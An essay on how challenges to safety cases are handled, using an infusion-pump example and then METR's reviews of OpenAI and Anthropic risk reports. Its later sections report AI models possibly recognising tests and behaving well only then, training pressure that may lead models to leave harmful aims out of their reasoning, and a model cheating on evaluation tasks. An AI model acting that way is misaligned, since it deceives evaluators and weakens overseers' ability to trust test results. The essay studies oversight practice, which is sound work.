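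For now, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts set the threshold and assess the risks as well as they can. This lets an author write "minor" beside anything inconvenient. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which concerns an AI developer, recommends that the reviewer confirm, for each remaining defeater in a safety-critical system, that someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. The same check would suit the pump, and the devices committee would have to be among those told of the risk because its patients bear it. The reviewer may also want to estimate the risk before reading the developer's figure, to avoid being swayed by it.

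### Better notation or a better process?

Engineers more often draw safety cases in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) than write them in Assurance 2.0. GSN is a set of symbols for claims, evidence and the links between them, and volunteers from the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintain its standard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) presents new symbols for challenges and refers to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

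A dashed arrow runs from a counter-argument or piece of counter-evidence to whatever element or link between elements it challenges. A cross over the target shows that the challenge has defeated it. Number 14 would be an arrow pointing at the link between the alarm and the nurse. A reader could see at a glance whether the challenge was unresolved, had succeeded, or had itself been challenged.

The diagram's symbols do not make a finding binding. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the GSN standard treats the effect of a defeated claim on the rest of the argument as "a matter for expert judgement". The standard also lets practitioners choose whether to keep the challenges in the finished diagram. In one program for drawing these diagrams, the user marks a claim as defeated by typing "defeated: true" beside it, according to the manual page *Dialectic Extension*. The pump's author could leave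 out that line, or cross out the link to the nurse but leave the top claim unmarked.

An automatic rule that rejects a claim whenever a claim beneath it is defeated can raise a false alarm, because the defeated claim may be only one of two good reasons for the claim above. Experts are also likely to redraw the argument once they find a serious flaw in it. These are reasons to let reviewers judge how far a defeat matters. But in a ritual challenge the reviewers already believe that the system is safe, so they may decide that it doesn't matter.

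The working group's summary of the changes emphasises that using GSN alone does not create a good argument and that it needs a process of review and challenge as well. The standard, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), includes a step-by-step review process that the safety researcher Tim Kelly first published in 2007.

Hawkins argues that better practice needs no new notation or tools. He proposes changing when challenge happens. In his method, the safety case's author builds one level of the argument, looks for significant challenges to it, and chooses and carries out a response to each before starting the next level. Independent reviewers examine the result at one or more milestones.

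For the pump, the question about the nurse would have come up while the maker could still easily change the design. Hawkins's rule also blocks progress on the safety case, which the author cares about.

The weak point is that the safety case's author decides when a response is good enough. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, one challenge is that users might modify the pump. The development team responds that it doesn't believe anyone credibly could, and cites tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. The tests may well justify this, but nobody outside the team has to agree before the team removes the challenge from the main diagram. Independent reviewers see the case later, and Hawkins wants developers to act effectively on their findings, but he does not say who decides whether the developers have done so.

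Hawkins also raises the challenge that people may not use the pump as the guide describes. The answer is a new argument about training, correct use and independent audits, but some of its evidence, such as the audit reports, can't exist until hospitals have the pump. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, the missing evidence would leave the claim unsupported. Hawkins's approach is more practical because it doesn't require audits before the pump is in use. However, the approver then has to rely on evidence that has only been promised, and needs to know which claims depend on it.

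Hawkins is clearer about challenges that arise after approval. While people assess such a challenge and update the case, the operator may need to restrict the system or stop using it, so a challenge can change how the system is used before anyone has confirmed it. If the night nurse writes that she can't hear the alarm, the hospital could move the pumps to wards where a nurse is always close by while somebody checks. Hawkins illustrates his method only with this simplified pump and says it still has to be tested on more complex examples and by independent developers.

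### Who sees the answer?

An approver who gets only the final argument can't tell what objections people raised to it. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who thinks this is right: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". On this view, evaluators should judge the finished argument without being influenced by the developers' record of doubts. Others want to know whether the developers considered the same doubts they have while reading. The Assurance 2.0 software can show or hide these recorded doubts, called defeaters, and Hawkins suggests the same for GSN.

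As a good compromise, evaluators could read the case with the defeaters hidden, write down their own doubts, and then view the recorded defeaters. They would not need to reinvestigate doubts the author had already investigated well, and those that appear only on their own list would deserve more attention. This order also prevents the author from steering the review by choosing easy objections.

Gohar and colleagues specify what the record should contain. Their Defeater Card is a form for a single defeater, based on 16 criteria. A card for number 14 would include:

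- who raised the doubt, what they know about hospital alarms, and what prompted it;
- which part of the argument it affects, and on what kind of ward;
- how likely and how serious the consequences are;
- the reason for dismissing it, if someone did, with the challenger's reply;
- the limits of any remedy, and the risk that remains;
- the events that should reopen it, such as a move to single rooms with closed doors.

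The last item would have been useful two years later, when a new reviewer had to rediscover the problem and raise it as comment 57. Gohar and colleagues want challengers, as well as authors, to give their reasons. They think a challenge without a stated rationale can't be properly evaluated or rebutted, and they hope that requiring one will discourage frivolous objections.

A card doesn't stop anything by itself, because an author can fill in all 16 items with weak answers and a busy committee can leave the cards unread. Gohar and colleagues tried the card on two case studies of their own and left user studies for later, so nobody yet knows whether the card changes what approvers do.

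The table applies the four questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who closes a finding | While it is open | Who sees the answer | A way to comply without change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump's first log | The challenger, by accepting a reply | The committee can still approve | Author and challenger | Send a reply that misses the point |
| GSN challenge symbols | Whoever edits the diagram | The diagram shows the challenge | Readers, if the author keeps it | Leave out the cross |
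| Assurance 2.0 | Whoever refutes or relabels the defeater | The top claim is unsupported | Readers who display defeaters | Relabel the doubt as an assumption |
| Hawkins's process | The author, before independent review | Work on the next level waits | Readers who display challenges | Accept one's own rebuttal |
| Defeater Cards | Not fixed by the card | Nothing stops | Anyone who reads the card | Record a weak reason |

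None of the five gives a particular person power over the approval. The organisation that runs the review or relies on it has to grant that power.

### Incentives, competence and influence

Banks face a similar problem with the mathematical models they use to estimate risks. In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of these models, which they said depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence. The three terms are useful outside banking because a review can fail on any one of them while the other two look excellent.

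Competence mainly affects d, the chance that the challenge raises a serious flaw if there is one. Influence mainly affects b, the chance that a correct finding changes something. Incentives affect both, since a challenger who loses work by objecting may search less thoroughly and give in sooner. The challenger in the pump's first review was competent enough to find the gap, but she lacked influence because her refusal would have had no consequence. She also had little incentive to refuse when her manager wanted her back.

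The US Navy's submarine reviewers have influence because they answer to a senior official who can order corrections. Organisations often respond to a failed review by hiring better experts, but this does not increase the reviewers' influence.

A hospital could give the pump's challenger similar influence with a few rules. She would mark a finding as blocking if she thought it could make the top claim false, and the committee would not vote on use in ordinary wards while any blocking finding was open. Only she could close a blocking finding, unless the maker appealed to someone who works for neither the maker nor the committee. The committee would read the full exchange on every blocking finding, including closed ones. Under these rules she could still have accepted the reply about loudness, but the committee would have read it.

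### What a veto costs

A challenger who can stop unsafe systems will sometimes stop safe ones. Suppose 20 of 100 safety cases are flawed. The challenger raises the serious flaw in 90% of the flawed cases, which is 18, and wrongly objects to 20% of the sound ones, which is 16. If her findings are binding, she stops 34 cases, and nearly half of them are sound.

The table uses invented figures to compare this with other arrangements. In the advisory version, only one finding in ten has any effect, whether it is right or wrong. In the version with an appeal, an independent panel releases three-quarters of the sound cases she stopped and a tenth of the flawed ones.

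| Arrangement | Flawed cases stopped | Sound cases stopped | Cases approved | Flawed share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| Advisory findings | 1.8 | 1.6 | 96.6 | 18.8% |
| Binding findings | 18 | 16 | 66 | 3.0% |
| Binding findings with an appeal | 16.2 | 4 | 79.8 | 4.8% |

Whether the veto is worth having depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the share of cases that are flawed and f the false-alarm rate. A veto does more good than harm if

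(cost of approving a flawed case) / (cost of stopping a sound one) > f(1 − p) / (d·p).

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 0.89, so the veto is worth having even if approving a flawed case is only as bad as stopping a sound one. If only two cases in 100 are flawed, it rises to 10.9, and approving a flawed case would have to be about 11 times as bad. That is easy to believe of a pump that could kill patients, but stopping a sound pump can also harm patients, as well as lose money, because they stay on older pumps that may be more dangerous.

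A weak challenger is a poor choice to hold a veto. If d were 0.42, as in the seeding test on the revised pump, and nothing else changed, she would stop 8.4 flawed cases and still stop 16 sound ones. An organisation should therefore have some evidence of what its reviewers can find before it makes their findings binding.

The chance of wrongly blocking a sound case also rises with the number of binding findings. If findings are independent, a case with 31 of them reaches a false-alarm rate of 20% when each has just a 0.7% chance of blocking approval without good reason. At 5% per finding, about 80% of such cases would be blocked at least once. A rule that made every comment binding, even those about spelling, would soon halt approvals, and managers would then have good reason to abolish it. It makes more sense to reserve the veto for findings that could invalidate the top claim.

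### Objections to giving challengers a veto

Someone who can block an approval can also use that power to get something else, which economists call hold-up. The pump's challenger might work for a division that makes alarms, and keep number 14 open until the maker agrees to buy one. A more common form is probably an honest challenger who keeps asking for more evidence. After the maker times responses on one ward, she asks for timings from a second hospital, then from a third.

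Requiring her to say in advance what would settle the finding deals with much of this. For number 14, she could ask for response times from typical wards at night, with the door shut and other alarms sounding, and state how many late responses she would tolerate. The maker then knows what to deliver. If the ward study turns up a new problem, she can raise a new finding with its own reason. The requirement also helps her, because a reply about loudness plainly isn't what she asked for.

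Time limits help only if the right thing happens when they expire. If an unresolved finding lapses after 30 days, the author can win by doing nothing. If the application for approval lapses instead, the author has a reason to answer, but the challenger can win by not responding to that answer. Each side therefore needs its own deadline. The application lapses if the author doesn't answer in time, and the unresolved finding goes to the appeal panel if the challenger doesn't respond to an answer within, say, ten working days.

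Sending a disputed finding to the panel after two replies would also make a tired challenger less likely to give in. If she has a 30% chance of giving in to each inadequate reply, she has a 51% chance of giving in within two replies and an 83% chance within five.

A second objection is that a veto blurs responsibility. The author may take less care, expecting the challenger to catch any mistakes, and the committee may approve whatever the challenger has passed. If the pump harms someone, each can say that another was responsible. Officials and consultants did this after the deaths in Australia's home insulation program, each saying that the other had identified the risks.

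The usual reply is to have a named person accept the remaining risk in writing. The approver can still overrule a finding, as the committee might if the old pumps are worse, but has to say so under their own name. Bloomfield and Rushby propose ending an evaluation with a similar statement, which they call a sentencing statement, in which the assessor declares whether the system is adequately safe and explains why that judgement deserves trust. Their suggested headings include that the assessor understands the system, has actively explored doubts, and has identified what evidence could disprove the case.

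Signing can become a ritual too, if an assessor copies the headings from the last project and signs beneath them. The item about disproof is the hardest to fake because its answer has to be specific to the system. For the pump, "a trial in which nurses respond late to more than one alarm in 20" would be a real answer, but "any evidence of unsafe operation" would be too general.

The signatory also has to know what they are accepting. The minister who approved the Ajax armoured vehicle did not know this, because the advice he received omitted much of the known risk. A written acceptance should therefore quote the challenger's finding and give the best estimate of the risk, or state that nobody has one.

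Self-censorship is harder to deal with. A challenger may freely mention a doubt when it is only a comment, but hesitate when it will delay a product by months and everyone will know who caused the delay. Making findings binding could then raise b and lower d.

The earlier model shows when this would cancel the benefit. Suppose a share b of correct findings had an effect when they were advisory, and all of them do once they are binding. If the challenger still raises a share s of the serious flaws she used to raise, the chance of stopping a flawed case changes from d·b to s·d. Binding findings therefore stop more flawed cases as long as s is greater than b. If only one correct finding in ten used to have an effect, she could withhold most of her findings and the change would still be worth making. In an organisation that already acted on 80% of correct findings, the change would do harm if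 she withheld more than a fifth.

This treats all serious flaws alike, but in practice she may be most reluctant to report the ones that would cause the longest delay, which could also be the most dangerous. No study described here has measured how much challengers hold back when their findings become binding.

Letting the reviewer choose between a blocking finding and an ordinary comment should reduce the pressure. If she is unsure about the nurse, she can record the doubt as a comment without stopping the pump, and the committee can decide to treat it as blocking. The maker may then press her to downgrade every finding, so the log should keep her original choice and show who asked her to change it.

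## Can outside reviewers change an AI developer's safety case?

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use. In four cases, the public can read both a reviewer's challenge to such an argument and the developer's response. All four reviews come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

### What the developers publish

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, and define a safety case much as other safety engineers do. In place of a classical safety case, AI developers usually publish some mixture of three things:

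- A system card, or model card, describes a model and the results of its tests.
- A framework determination states whether the model has reached a capability threshold in the developer's own safety policy. OpenAI, for example, decides whether a model has reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity.
- A risk report argues for a conclusion about how much risk the developer's models pose, which makes it the closest of the three to a safety case.

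Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out who approves the company's risk reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. When a hospital buys infusion pumps, by contrast, its own devices committee makes the decision, not the manufacturer's chief executive.

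If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management, must also approve the report.

### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach "High" capability. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

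METR (2025) saw a description of the training data and tasks, transcripts from a trial on another model, and an early draft of OpenAI's paper. It also questioned OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether releasing the model was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI implemented is as follows.

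| Type of recommendation | Urgent | All |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI's model card reports nine adopted, which leaves eight declined. METR's figures leave nine declined, including one that METR describes as partially addressed. Counting that one as adopted would reconcile the totals, although METR doesn't say that this explains the difference.

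OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11, so it seems to have taken METR's priorities seriously. It reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated performance. But METR counted at least one recommendation as implemented when OpenAI had only partly followed it. METR had asked for graphs showing how results on the biology and cybersecurity tests change when a model gets more computing time, and OpenAI provided them for one test.

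OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR thought the ProtocolQA result might decide how OpenAI classified a model. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them.

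According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, and on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained model's performance. OpenAI may have good reasons to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but without the thresholds, an outsider can't tell what result would have led it to classify the model as High, and so can't judge how severe the test was.

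These numbers don't measure b, the chance that a correct finding changes something. Most of the recommendations were for better tests, and a developer can decline such a recommendation without leaving a known flaw in its argument.

### Errors that questions exposed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first risk report, covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use. Anthropic presents it as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. The report assesses the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that make a later catastrophe more likely, and concludes that this risk was very low but not fully negligible.

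According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft critique by another Anthropic team and some of the underlying test data. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions they wanted to rely on and asked whether it could confirm each one.

Part of the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Researchers read this for signs of harmful aims. But if training penalises a model for writing down such aims, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent aims. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

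This is the clearest example in the four reviews of a challenge that changed an argument. METR's request made the author check a belief, so METR did not have to find the error itself.

METR's other check on the answers was much weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant employees had known that an answer was wrong, one interview would have had a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten interviews about 89%.

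A later review found a counting mistake. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. The model had done so well on most autonomy tests that those tests could no longer set an upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

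Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold, although three had at first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR initially accepted that all five had changed their answers. Anthropic then told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) describes this as miscounting a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and removed the objection from its updated review.

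The correction leaves 15 negative answers instead of 16, which hardly affects the argument. The wording of the survey matters much more. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 40% would both have chosen it. Such answers are therefore just as likely when everyone thinks the chance is 40% as when everyone thinks it is 1%. By I. J. Good's measure, they provide no evidence that the chance is "very low" rather than 40%.

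Anthropic also questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Rae and Alexander saw a similar asymmetry in accidents, where managers examined bad news more strictly than good news. METR treated Anthropic's selective questioning as a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. It recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

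### An objection that returned

Answering some of METR's objections would take new research. In its 2025 review, METR doubted that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's behaviour were as informative as the company claimed, because the model might recognise when someone was testing it. A model with harmful aims could then behave well during the tests, and the false claim that it had no such aims would pass.

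Anthropic responded to many of the other objections. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's main conclusion. The doubt about the tests was one of the three significant issues that remained.

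Doubt about whether a model recognised tests came up again in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Opus 4.6. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It listed eight significant issues and 15 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed six minor issues and two significant ones: that Anthropic had considered too few ways in which training could produce harmful aims, and that it had not stated clearly enough what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. The doubt about whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests remained after the revision.

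METR had some evidence of its own that Anthropic's assessment had missed things. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and methods of looking for cheating for the two models. METR also marked its agreement as "uncertain" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from the company's assessment.

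The doubt about recognising tests may simply have remained because there was too little time to resolve it. METR shared its draft on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. Six days is enough to clarify an argument, but probably not to work out how often a model recognises a test and how that changes its behaviour. Even so, an approver who saw that eight issues had disappeared could easily overestimate the progress, because the hardest one remained.

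METR dropped a few other objections after Anthropic gave it information in private, so readers can't see all of the information that satisfied it. In one private answer, Anthropic disclosed that its tests of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

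### Evidence that came after release

The timing of METR's review also affected its conclusions. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). METR began its official review the next day and finished after the public had been using the model for weeks. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it said it would have been less confident without those weeks of use, which had brought no major incidents.

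METR relied on later evidence even more in its review of automated research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

Months of public experience are reasonable evidence for estimating the risk in April, but they weren't available when deciding on a release in February. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have classed some issues as "critical" if Anthropic could not supply enough. A critical issue is one serious enough for METR to disagree with the report's main conclusion. The same review might have ended differently before release. Public use is also poor evidence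 about rare events, as the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying showed.

Outsiders can't gather this kind of evidence about a model that the developer keeps to itself. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers a model that only the company will use and that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", an earlier Anthropic model. A reviewer would have to judge such a model from the developer's evidence and whatever tests the developer allowed.

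### Who could stop whom?

METR could not have stopped a release in any of the four cases.

| Subject of the review | Timing | What changed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Before release | Several tests and some training data | What result counts as "High" |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Already in use | The account of training pressure, among other passages | Whether the models recognised tests |
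| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Already in use | Parts of the argument | Whether the model recognised tests, and the upper limit of its abilities |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Already in use | The description of the survey result, as METR expected | Whether the survey could support "very low" |

The developers, however, had power over what METR published. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the gpt-oss review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considers confidential. The reference concerned the criteria for "High" capability, the subject of the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully adopted. Readers therefore can't see how that part of the paper changed. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

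Anthropic had a general right to veto both 2026 reviews but did not use it, and METR reports rewording only one minor issue to protect confidential information. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. A reviewer that could have its whole review blocked still has a reason to soften its criticism. METR called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate", which suggests that it didn't soften much. It wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

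METR does not report that any of its four reviews delayed or reversed a release. A developer may pause training or shelve a model after its own tests or an accident, which can be a sign of caution but doesn't show that outside criticism of a safety argument has any effect. Showing that would require a case where a developer delayed a model because a reviewer found a gap in the argument, even though the developer's own tests gave it no reason to stop.

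### Anthropic's rules after February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. If it could not provide the necessary safeguards in time, it would have had to stop. Anthropic (2026) replaced this approach on 24 February with two lists, one of measures it plans to take alone and one of more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry.

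Anthropic's commitment to the more demanding list now depends on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but an outside reviewer can't hold it to that.

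The policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that the public couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic, which writes the report, also decides whether the first condition applies. In February, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

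Since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review whether or not the two conditions apply, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This could make a real difference, because someone other than the author can now start a challenge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Trust had not used this power by the time Anthropic published its August report.

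A review under these rules would also come late. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and share it with the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require this. Reviewers may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information, an improvement on the veto of early 2026. However, the rules on outside review do not require the reviewer's agreement before a decision, or a response to the criticism, so by the tests for a binding finding, a critical review would inform the decision but not block it.

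About once a year, a different outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so it could find full compliance even if a risk report's argument was poor.

Anthropic can also change the claims it has to defend. Until May, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web points out that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may give the relevant people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat that concerns it. That may be right, but a reviewer who judges the models only against the new threshold would not learn whether they had crossed the old one.

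According to Anthropic, laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice are starting to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. Outsiders can hold a developer to a published framework, but a duty to publish one does not by itself let reviewers block a model because of what they find.

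### Why developers keep the decision

Anthropic's main reason for the February change is competition. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against promising to pause regardless of what others do. It also suits a company that earns money by continuing, and every other developer could use it to justify continuing too.

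Anthropic also says that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of risk reports, and that model testing often can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A reviewer with a veto would therefore sometimes block a safe model. The chief executive faces the same uncertainty, though, and has more to lose from a delay than an outside reviewer does.

In the long run, Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate, but it doesn't think one company can bring this about alone. Critics want outsiders to have a larger role now. The Next Web puts external review first among three things that would help settle doubts about the August report.

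The competition argument applies to delaying a model, but it is a much weaker reason for Anthropic to keep the final say on whether its evidence supports its conclusion. The company could leave that judgment to an outside reviewer and still decide for itself whether to release the model. For automated research, Anthropic would then have had to find better evidence than the survey or stop claiming that its report showed the risk to be very low. If it still wanted to release the model, the chief executive could have approved it with the reviewer's objection printed above the signature.
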